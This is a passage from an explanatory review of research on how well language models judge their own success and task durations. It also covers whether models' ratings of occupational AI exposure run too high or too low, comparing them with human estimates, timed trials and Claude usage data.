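People are often overconfident too, so the errors above do not necessarily make a model a worse judge than a human rater. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 502 people and two chatbots predicted the winners of American football games and, before the games were played, estimated how many of their own predictions would be correct.

| Forecaster | Expected to be right | Actually right | Typical error |
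|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 60.6% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.1% | 66.4% | 9.4 points |
| Google Bard | 65.7% | 56.7% | 11.2 points |

The last column shows the average distance between a forecaster's estimate and their result, in either direction. People's estimates were accurate as a group because overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out, but individuals were off by nearly 16 points on average. ChatGPT's average error was significantly smaller.

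That result is less impressive than it looks, because ChatGPT gave nearly the same estimate every week, close to 67%, while its actual results varied widely. Its estimates were accurate on average but showed no clear sign of predicting which weeks would go badly. The comparison also covers only nine weeks of ChatGPT predictions. On trivia and on interpreting drawings, according to Barkan and colleagues' account of the same research, the models were usually at least as good as people at telling which of their answers were right.

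In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B science questions at school, college and expert level. Like people, the models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. The human figures came from an earlier psychology experiment with different questions, so only the overall patterns are comparable.

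GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy more closely when it estimated its success without answering the questions. When it answered expert-level physics questions and rated its confidence in each answer, it got 43% right, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was also 43 points. When it only estimated how many of ten such questions it could answer, the gap was 21 points, with almost the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it. An exposure rater does not attempt the task, so it may avoid this part of the problem.

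When Xu and colleagues told language models to answer as an expert or a layman, stated confidence rose for the expert and fell for the layman, but accuracy stayed about the same. The models' stated confidence apparently reflected how confident such a person ought to sound.

Models and people differ most clearly in their forecasts of time. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, whereas AI agents tend to overestimate it. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median running times were 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

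In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found larger errors, with models forecasting durations four to seven times too long. They predicted minutes for work that took them seconds, which would make sense if they had learned durations from text about people. The same kind of system can therefore overestimate its chance of success while underestimating its speed, and a general tendency to overrate its own abilities would not explain both errors.

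### What models learn from training on self-prediction

Training can make models' self-predictions much more accurate, but the improvement does not fully carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

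The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of this gain may come from a change of method, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state their confidence as a number but read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity.

Yax and colleagues then looked at what the trained predictions were tracking. One candidate was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other was consistency, or how strongly the model favours one option over the rest, whether or not that option is correct. They define it as

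consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability among them. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

A model can answer a question consistently and still be wrong almost every time. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives 97% probability to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01. A model that judged its chances by its consistency would expect to get this question right.

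On unfamiliar topics, models' predictions of success often tracked their consistency more closely than their accuracy. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical topics and tested it on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the predictions again tracked consistency more closely.

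Tracking consistency is useful because a capable model usually gives the same answer each time when it knows the answer. This skill also appeared early in training and worked on every subject. Tracking accuracy came later and worked mainly on questions similar to those in training. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to the skill of an outsider who has watched the model and learned which topics it is bad at, which is little help in predicting how it will do on topics the outsider has not seen.

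Their explanation is that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth. If its training text contained a common error, the model may hold that error as firmly as a fact and have no internal way to tell the two apart. The experiments used small models and factual questions answered without reasoning, so larger models that can check their work may do better. But a model that has learned a common false belief about what chatbots can do may repeat it consistently and with high confidence.

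## From predicting success to estimating time saved

Language models often overestimate their chances of completing a task, as every model did in the coding tests by Barkan and colleagues. Their exposure ratings aren't necessarily too high as a result, because those ratings concern a worker using AI, not a model working alone. The worker can still save time with a draft that contains errors. If the worker has to check every figure against its source, though, the draft may save almost no time even when it is entirely correct.

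### What a rater has to estimate

Whether AI would halve the time a task takes depends on four things:

- how long the worker would need without AI (H)
- how long it takes to write the prompt, wait for the output and check it (C)
- how likely the output is to be unusable (p)
- how long it takes to put a failure right (R)

The expected share of time saved is

1 − (C + pR) / H

Exposure prompts do not ask for these figures, and a rater may just match the task to the abilities the prompt lists. But the label "exposed" is correct only if the figures show a time saving of at least half.

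Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, prompting and checking take 15 minutes, and the worker redoes the whole task whenever the AI fails. With a 10% failure rate, redoing the work adds 6 minutes on average, so the task takes 21 minutes, 65% less than by hand. With a 40% failure rate, it adds 24 minutes, so the task takes 39 minutes and the saving falls to 35%. At a 25% failure rate, the saving is 50%.

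If the true failure rate is 40% and an overconfident rater puts it at 10%, the rater will wrongly call the task exposed. An underconfident rater that puts a 10% failure rate at 40% will reject a task even though AI cuts the time it takes by 65%. Models tend to be underconfident on the easiest tasks, so they could wrongly reject routine office work.

The same 30-point error often doesn't change the label. The table keeps the 60-minute task and the full redo but changes the time for prompting and checking.

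| Prompting and checking | Saved at 10% failure | Saved at 40% failure | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 82% | 52% | No |
| 15 minutes | 65% | 35% | Yes |
| 30 minutes | 40% | 10% | No |

Overconfidence therefore inflates the ratings only of tasks that are fairly close to the threshold, and it is unclear how many are.

The saving also depends on how long a failure takes to fix. At a 40% failure rate, the saving rises from 35% to 55% if the worker can repair a bad draft in 30 minutes instead of starting again. The worker could also ask the AI to try again. If a second attempt takes another 15 minutes and is as likely to succeed as the first, the saving rises from 35% to 49%. But a model that fails once may fail every time, as Qwen3.5-9B did on the server login task.

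In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did a similar calculation with tasks that professionals from 44 occupations wrote based on their own jobs. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. The researchers estimated how much time an expert would save by asking a model to do the task first, reviewing its output, and doing the task by hand if the output was unsatisfactory.

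OpenAI's announcement said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts this with the result after allowing for review and failed work, which was that GPT-5 made the experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, saving 11% to 28% of their time. If only review time is counted, the saving would have been up to 72%, so failures removed much of the potential gain.

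By this estimate, GPT-5 fell well short of the exposure threshold on average, though it may have met it on some tasks. Models released since then should fail less often. But the GDPval prompts contained the full context of each task, which a real worker would have to gather and explain, so the time saved at work could be less than estimated.

### Checking and missed errors

Exposure also requires equal quality, so a worker can't count time saved by skipping the checks. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The careful analyst saves 62% of the time at equal quality. The other appears to save 93%, but the brief still contains two wrong figures that someone will have to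 deal with later.

How long a worker should check depends on how often the AI is wrong, so an overconfident rater could get both estimates wrong. Lijo models checking as a search for errors and derives the time that a well-informed worker would spend on it:

checking time = κ ln(q / q†)

Here κ is the average time to find an error, q is the AI's error rate, and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and q† is about 0.85%. The worker should check for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and for 19 minutes if it is wrong 40% of the time. On the 60-minute task, those 7 extra minutes of checking reduce the time saved at a 40% error rate from 35% to 23%.

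Lijo tested part of this model by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs that contained nine figures each. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. When he gave it the true rate, it missed none. The experiment used a single model and no human reviewers, but it shows how misplaced trust can make work look faster by reducing checks, which lets more errors through.

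### One line for many tasks

An exposure rater usually sees a one-line description of a whole class of tasks. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) notes that writing a report, for example, could take five minutes or five days. The rater has to guess which reports the description refers to and give them all a single label.

The label can depend on how the rater averages time savings. Suppose someone writes nine 10-minute summaries and one 10-hour report, and AI saves 80% of the time on each summary but only 10% on the report. The average saving per document is 73%, well above the threshold, but the saving in total hours is 19%, well below it. The definition of exposure does not specify which average to use, and Lijo shows that one average can indicate a saving while the other indicates a loss.

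The results on overconfidence are harder to apply here because a model that forecasts its success on a benchmark usually sees the details of a specific problem, while a rater labels a whole type of task. A rater could be badly overconfident about difficult reports and still label report writing correctly if most reports are easy.

### Models' estimates of time

Researchers have tested models' estimates of task time without AI more thoroughly than their estimates of task time with it. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. The estimates without AI averaged about 90 minutes, and comparing the two sets of estimates gives a time saving of about 80%.

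To check the unaided times, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software jobs for which developers had recorded their hours. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The developers' own estimates scored 0.50, although the developers knew the code and Claude had not seen it. When Anthropic showed Claude ten jobs with their real times, the correlation for the others fell to 0.39.

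Claude's estimates were too long overall and varied too little, so short tasks looked longer than they were and long tasks looked shorter. This could distort exposure ratings. If a 10-minute task takes 8 minutes to prompt and check, AI saves 20% of the time. A rater that estimates the task at 30 minutes by hand would put the saving at 73%. Long tasks could look less exposed than they are. But if a rater also overestimates the time with AI in the same proportion, the errors cancel, because the percentage saved depends only on the ratio of the two times.

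Anthropic had no recorded times against which to check Claude's estimates of how long tasks took with AI. The prompt told Claude to include time spent reviewing its answers. But Claude could not see what users did after they closed the chat, so Anthropic warns that the estimated savings may be too high. Earlier randomised trials, many of them with older models, mostly found time savings of 14% to 56%.

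Anthropic also used the estimates to project that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. According to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, an article by the technology vendor Gend, Anthropic later cut this by nearly half, to about 1.0, after allowing for how reliably Claude completes tasks.

In a smaller study, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, used GPT-5 to estimate how long its own staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code would have taken without AI. METR compared 34 of these estimates with estimates by staff. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were longer, possibly because GPT-5 was estimating for a generic experienced engineer, while the staff were specialists who work faster on familiar tasks. GPT-5 also tended to count a task as successful when the user left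 without complaint.

A twofold difference in the estimated unaided time can change a task's label. If a task actually takes 30 minutes by hand, and using AI takes 15 minutes of prompting and checking with a 10% chance of a full redo, AI saves 40% of the time. A rater that doubles the unaided time to 60 minutes would estimate a saving of 65%, as in the earlier example. However, the METR comparison was with people's guesses, so it does not establish whose figures were closer to the truth.

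In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) compared models' time estimates with recorded times. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro reference examples and asked how long human experts would need for a set of cybersecurity challenges. Both models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On a set of software problems, their estimates again varied too little, and the longer tasks were hard to tell apart.

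Liu and colleagues got better estimates of human task time from records of which models had solved which tasks than from the models' own judgments. They worked out each task's difficulty from these records and converted it into human time using other tasks whose human times were known. For the cybersecurity challenges that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of these estimates were between half and double the recorded human time.

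Models can also estimate how fast they are compared with people. In an early experiment for *AgentTime*, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a ratio of about three. Neither model predicted that it would be faster on short tasks, but on long ones the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold. A fourfold speed advantage would save 75% of the worker's time if the worker only had to wait for the output, but the worker also has to prompt, check and sometimes redo the work. However, waiting takes up little of the worker's time if they can do something else meanwhile.

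Some estimates seem to reflect how difficult a task sounds. Garikaparthi gave models pairs of tasks in which the harder-sounding one was quicker for them, and asked which would take longer. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 pairs right. He chose these pairs to defeat simple rules of thumb, so the score is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Models were almost always right on random pairs. But a rater that relies on how difficult a task sounds could still go wrong in cases like the ones he chose.

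### People's estimates of time saved

People also misjudge time savings, even when they know how long a task takes by hand. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that took less than five minutes, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One group of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. A second group of 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, and 307 people were in both groups.

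| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People expected AI to save 56% of the time, just enough for the tasks to count as exposed, but it saved 8%. They accurately estimated how long the tasks would take without AI, but the tasks took twice as long with AI as they expected. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and reading and using the reply took another 38. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it.

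AI failures can't explain this gap, because the researchers removed wrong and low-quality answers before comparing the times. A rater could predict an AI's success rate perfectly and still make the same mistake. But the overhead matters most on very short tasks, because the same minute and a half of prompting and reading would hardly affect an hour's work.

Experience with AI did not correct the error. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

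Experts can be wrong about longer tasks as well. In METR's 2025 trial, described by the programmer Simon Willison, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

The effect of AI on individual tasks could differ widely from that average. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo reanalysed the data and calculated that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the 246 tasks or as many as 82%. The trial therefore can't show which programming tasks are exposed.

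METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges that run from a substantial saving to a 9% slowdown. They also probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

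Developers who wrongly believe that AI has saved them time may say so online, and a model trained on their posts could overrate AI's usefulness for programming. Reports of the 19% slowdown could instead lower its ratings, even though later tools probably made developers faster.

But models can make different mistakes from people. The people in Yu and colleagues' study estimated unaided time well but underestimated the time with AI, while the models tested by Anthropic and by Liu and colleagues tended to overestimate unaided time. Both errors inflate the estimated saving, so a model that made both would overestimate it even if it predicted the AI's success rate exactly.

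## Whether exposure ratings run too high or too low

A model that overestimates AI's success rate, or the time a task takes without AI, will tend to rate too many tasks as exposed, while a model with old information about AI may rate too few. To see which error is larger, researchers would have to time workers on a large, representative sample of tasks, with and without AI. Without such a sample, they have compared the ratings with other models' ratings, human judgements and records of AI use.

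### Ratings by other models

Yin and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate identical task descriptions using the rubric that GPT-4 had used in "GPTs are GPTs". Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

Other accounts give the range as 14% to 51% but disagree about what the percentages measure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* treats them as mean exposure scores of 0.14 and 0.51. Northwestern University, which includes GPT-4 in the comparison, describes them as the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor calls them the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Mean exposure is the most likely reading, because the paper's abstract uses that term and 0.51 is 3.6 times 0.14. Northwestern gives a separate range of 3% to 51% for high-risk occupations, and the shared 51% may explain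 the confusion.

If the models were rating the same thing, their averages can't all be right, but the gap between them does not show which are wrong. If the true average were 0.30, the lowest rater would be too low and the highest too high. At 0.60 every rater would be too low, and at 0.10 every rater would be too high. The middle of the range is not necessarily more accurate, because the errors may not fall evenly on both sides of the true average.

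The choice of rater also changed Yin and colleagues' estimates of how exposure relates to employment. In data on individuals, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold. In county data, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one rater but positive and insignificant with another. Yin's article describes the positive result as predicting employment gains, which is too strong for an estimate that could easily be zero.

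The models also disagree about particular jobs. Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". Henseke and colleagues found much closer agreement in their British panel, where rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

Part of this contrast may come from the form of the question. Under the original rubric, a model must choose one label per task, whereas Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each label. Suppose a model gives a task a 51% probability of being E1 and a 49% probability of being E0. If it must choose one label, the task scores 1, and a slight shift toward E0 would drop the score to 0. The same shift would barely change a score based on the probabilities.

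Henseke and colleagues also had one model rate the tasks with the original rubric. Its agreement with its own earlier ratings was only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models. The change of rubric raised its mean exposure rating to 0.54, above the nine models' earlier means, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.46.

Models can agree more closely when the questions are more specific. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used three models to score each task on eight properties, such as whether someone could verify the result. The main model's occupation scores had correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 with those of the other two, and the three models' averages were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. But the index measures how feasible it would be to train an AI system on a task, not how much time AI saves. About 44% of the tasks also scored zero at the outset because they were physical, and agreement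 on these easy cases raises the correlations.

Combining several measures also does not establish the true level of exposure. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) treats published exposure measures as imperfect readings of one underlying quantity. The estimated link between exposure and employment after 2022 differed elevenfold across six measures, and it had the opposite sign with a measure by the economist Michael Webb, which compares task descriptions with the text of AI patents.

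Ogut and Yin set Webb's measure aside because it seemed to measure something else, then combined the other five, four of which came from language models. Allowing for differences in how the five stretch the scale changed the combined estimate by only about 1.2% in either direction. The estimate is precise, but the method defines the true scale as the average of the five, so if all of them exaggerated high exposure in the same way, the combined estimate would too. Ogut and Yin acknowledge that the measures alone cannot reveal such a shared distortion.

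None of these comparisons shows whether a model rates its own maker's systems higher. Yin and colleagues changed only the rater model, and Henseke and colleagues asked all nine raters about generative AI in general. A high score from Claude could therefore come from a generous reading of the rubric or from optimism about every company's AI.

In the British panel, models from the same company seem to have little in common as raters. Henseke and colleagues attribute 11% of the variation due to raters to the company, 17% to the model version, and the rest to how individual models rated particular cells. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the tasks in an international OECD survey. Gemini's own British ratings predicted these new ratings less well than any other model's British ratings did.

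### Ratings by people

A panel of models could agree because language models share a bias that people do not have. Henseke and colleagues checked for this by comparing their index with the two sets of scores from "GPTs are GPTs", one by human annotators and one by GPT-4. The index had a rank correlation of 0.758 with the human scores and 0.753 with GPT-4's.

If the bias were peculiar to machines, the index should match GPT-4's scores better, because both would contain it. Suppose that true exposure has a variance of 1 across occupations and that every model adds a bias with a variance of 0.25, unrelated to true exposure. The new index contains both, so its variance is 1.25. GPT-4's scores contain both plus random error of 0.50. The human scores contain true exposure and separate errors of 0.75. The correlations with the new index are then

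GPT-4 scores: 1.25 / √(1.25 × 1.75) = 0.85

human scores: 1 / √(1.25 × 1.75) = 0.68

Now suppose that people have the same bias as the models, and that the human scores contain as much random error as GPT-4's. Both correlations would then be 0.85. The nearly equal figures that Henseke and colleagues found are therefore evidence against a large bias unique to machines, but they are also what we would expect if people and models make the same mistakes.

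There could still be a machine bias if GPT-4's scores were much noisier than the human ones, because the noise would lower their correlation with the index. In the example, GPT-4's scores would need about twice as much random error as the human ones for this to happen. Tuning GPT-4's prompt towards human labels would also have made the two sets of scores more alike.

Another of Henseke and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. When they added three measures based on human judgements of generative AI, the link between their index and workers' reported AI use weakened from 22.0 to 16.0 percentage points. Adding GPT-4's scores as well reduced it only to 15.4 points. GPT-4's scores apparently contained little relevant information that the human-based measures lacked.

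People and models quite plausibly share a bias. The 2023 annotators knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs, and the people in Yu and colleagues' experiment greatly overestimated how much time a chatbot would save. A model that learned from such people's opinions could agree with them and still be wrong.

These correlations measure only how the ratings rank, not whether they run too high or too low. In "GPTs are GPTs", GPT-4 and people gave the E1 label, which covers what a chatbot can do alone, to about the same share of tasks, so GPT-4 did not overrate this ability relative to people.

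Other models have rated exposure both higher and lower than human experts have. *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) reports exposure scores from experts, GPT-4, and the Chinese models GLM and InternLM. The table gives the scores for four groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Experts | GLM | GPT-4 | InternLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific researchers | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
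| Engineers and technicians | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Agricultural technicians | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Aircraft and marine technicians | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

GLM's ratings were 0.19 to 0.30 above the experts' in all four groups, while GPT-4's were below the experts' in all four, usually by a little. These are old models, and the experts may have been wrong too. But given these figures, it is hard to argue that language models as a class give higher or lower ratings than people do.

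### Claude usage as a yardstick

Mouchel and colleagues make the most direct claim that ratings are too high, having compared them with records of AI use in May 2026. Three open models, from the Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 families, rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The rubric described a 2026 AI agent that could browse the web and use office software.

Each model produced one set of zero-shot ratings and another set grounded in evidence drawn from more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. The grounded ratings also used survey data on the occupation's working conditions, such as how much face-to-face contact the job involves.

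Mouchel and colleagues then plotted the average exposure of broad occupational groups against a measure of how much people use Claude for the work. Qwen3's zero-shot ratings and GPT-4's 2023 scores were often far above usage. In some groups Qwen3's were further above it than GPT-4's, despite the newer model and rubric. Giving Qwen3 the evidence brought its ratings down towards usage. Mouchel and colleagues concluded that models without evidence "tend to hallucinate overly optimistic time-savings", which inflates exposure indices.

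Two other results support the grounded ratings. Giving the models evidence raised the correlation between occupations' exposure ratings and Claude usage by 3.5% for Gemma, 4% for Qwen3 and 9.2% for Ministral. Changing the models' randomness setting altered more than 20% of the zero-shot labels but fewer than 1.6% of the grounded ones, although consistent labels can still be wrong.

Five people also judged 200 cases where the grounded and zero-shot labels differed. Most of them preferred the grounded label in 70.1% of cases and the zero-shot label in 24.3%. The judges were the authors and members of their research group, but they saw the labels in random order and without the models' reasoning. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

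These results suggest that evidence improves some labels. The claim that zero-shot ratings are inflated depends more on comparing levels, which works only if exposure and usage are on the same scale. Suppose an occupation has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI could halve the time on 60 of them. Workers use Claude for 15 of the 60 and another company's assistant for 20, and their employer forbids AI for the other 25. A perfectly accurate exposure score would be 0.60, while the share of tasks done with Claude would be 0.15, so the two would differ by 0.45 without any rating error.

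Mouchel and colleagues present much of this case against their own conclusion. They write that observed usage can "severely understate" what AI can do where organisations adopt it slowly, and that it depends on one platform's users. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a paper from November, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) go further, writing that it "says little" if exposure exceeds Claude usage, because usage on one platform is a lower bound on what AI could do. On that view, a gap between exposure and usage is expected even when the ratings are right.

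Surveys of workers support this reply. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, linked a national US survey of AI use to detailed occupations and tasks. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. If one bookkeeper uses it to reconcile accounts and another with the same duties does not, AI's abilities cannot explain the difference. Adoption also differs from one occupation or task to another, and in their data exposure scores account for only part of those differences.

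Claude's users are also unlike the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through its business interface. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and produce 0.7% of conversations. A useful application in a restaurant kitchen may therefore be much less visible in the data than a minor one in software development.

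This affects comparisons between jobs as well as the overall level. Yin and Ogut built an exposure measure from the 2023 scores and Claude conversations, then used it to estimate the link between exposure and employment. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the estimate in every release of the data that allowed the comparison. Adjusting the mix of occupations to match the workforce shrank the estimate by 93% with Claude data and by 42% with Microsoft Copilot data.

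### How the 2023 scores enter the usage measure

The usage measure in Mouchel and colleagues' comparison is not a plain record of behaviour. It comes from Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), which combines Claude conversations with the scores from "GPTs are GPTs". Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula in their November paper. For each task i, Anthropic calculates a quantity called penetration:

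penetration_i = 1{use_i ≥ 100} × 1{β_i ≥ 0.5} × α_i

Each expression in curly brackets equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The first condition is at least 100 recorded work uses, about 0.0025% of the traffic. The second is a 2023 exposure score (β) of at least 0.5, which means a label of E1 or E2. The last term, α, runs from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. This α is unrelated to the exposure measure of the same name in "GPTs are GPTs".

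The table applies the formula to four invented tasks.

| Recorded uses | 2023 score (β) | α | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The task with 5,000 uses gets a penetration of zero because the 2023 scores rated it unexposed. However often people use Claude for such a task, the measure can make the 2023 scores look too high but never too low. A newer rater that correctly rated the task as exposed would look wrong by this measure.

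The two tests also keep the average low. Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the tasks they matched to the Claude data have a penetration above zero, and that the mean is 0.067. To match that mean, a rater would have to treat nearly every task as unexposed, including many that AI can probably speed up.

The filter makes the 2023 scores look better at ranking tasks, too. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the scores separate tasks with recorded use from tasks without it. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.766 on all the test tasks but only 0.543 on those that pass the filter. Most of the apparent success came from tasks whose scores the filter had set to zero. Ratings from newer models reached 0.642 to 0.670 on the tasks that pass. The 2023 scores are at some disadvantage there because they can only be 0.5 or 1, but the newer ratings still did better after Mouchel and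 colleagues rounded them to equally coarse scores.

It is unclear how many tasks the filter hides. By Anthropic's figures, it discards only 3% of Claude usage, the share that goes to tasks with a 2023 score of zero. But a task needs only 0.0025% of the traffic to pass the first test, so 3% would be enough for up to 1,200 tasks if both percentages refer to similar traffic. The real number is probably much smaller because use is rarely spread so evenly. For comparison, 1,288 tasks in Mouchel and colleagues' sample have a penetration above zero.

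In Anthropic's unfiltered figures, tasks with a 2023 score of 1 account for 68% of Claude usage, although people and GPT-4 each gave that score to only about 15% of tasks. The scores therefore identified the kind of work that would attract the most use. This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.543, because a few very popular tasks can account for most usage, but the AUROC gives a task with 100 uses the same weight as one with 100,000.

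Use of Claude for tasks rated unexposed can also suggest that newer ratings are too low. In the November paper, the average grounded rating of seven models put 12.3% of the tasks with recorded use in the unexposed class. But recorded use doesn't mean AI halved the time a task takes. Many of these tasks include drafting or paperwork, which Claude may speed up while the rest of the task takes as long as before.

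### Rankings and assistant traffic

Henseke and colleagues avoided the 2023 filter by using each kind of work's share of all Claude conversations. They took 630 clusters of conversations published by Anthropic, such as drafting professional emails, and had a Gemini model match them to the 44 work activities in their survey. They then compared how those activities ranked by exposure and by share of conversations within each occupational group.

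An activity ranked 50 places higher out of 100 by exposure ranked about 26 places higher by traffic. This figure ranged from 23 to 28 places across the nine raters. It was 29 when a DeepSeek model matched conversations to activities, and 19 when a simpler program did so by comparing the meanings of texts. The link between exposure and traffic is therefore unlikely to depend on one rater or on how one model sorted the conversations.

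This is some of the best evidence that exposure rankings reflect how people use AI, but it covers only 44 broad activities and the users of one assistant. Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. If that happened here, activities such as writing documents, which models also rate highly, could have been assigned too many conversations. Newer models may also have been trained on reports of AI use.

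The result also cannot show whether the ratings are too high overall, because the researchers compared only rankings. Traffic measures how often people use Claude for an activity, which depends on how common the activity is. People may ask for help with emails more often than with contracts only because they write more emails.

### Exposure or cognitive work

An exposure ranking could correlate with AI use without containing much information about AI. Language models work with text and ideas, so a rater could score many tasks correctly just by rating mental work high and manual work low. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the best-known indices largely do this.

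Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's 2023 exposure scores correlated at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with an index of manual ability. The older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which draws on crowd workers' opinions, correlated even more strongly, at 0.85 and −0.91. More exposed occupations pay more on average, but on both indices they paid less once Rai accounted for cognitive content. Rai concludes that the scores are mostly a new label for cognitive work, and that the problem comes from relying on judgements, whether by people or by models.

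High correlations alone do not establish this. An accurate measure of exposure to language models should correlate with cognitive work, because a chatbot can draft a report but cannot lay bricks. With a correlation of 0.70, the GPT-4 scores share about half of their variance with the cognitive index (0.70² = 0.49), so the rest could reflect other information. The scores share more of their variance with manual work, about 69%.

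The reversed wage association may even be evidence that the scores measure something beyond cognitive content. If they only relabeled cognitive work, they should have little association with wages once cognitive content is held constant. A negative association could arise if, among jobs that need similar mental ability, those with more routine document work are both more exposed and worse paid. But errors in the scores could also produce it, and wages depend on much besides AI, so Rai's test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

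Rai contrasts the two indices with Webb's patent-based measure, which has almost no correlation with GPT-4's scores (−0.03) and only a weak one with cognitive content (0.13). Ogut and Yin also found that Webb's measure behaves differently from the others. But Webb published it in 2020, before ChatGPT, and AI patents from that period cover many technologies besides language models. Its weak correlation with cognitive content doesn't make it a better measure of what a chatbot can do, and Rai notes that its validity is untested.

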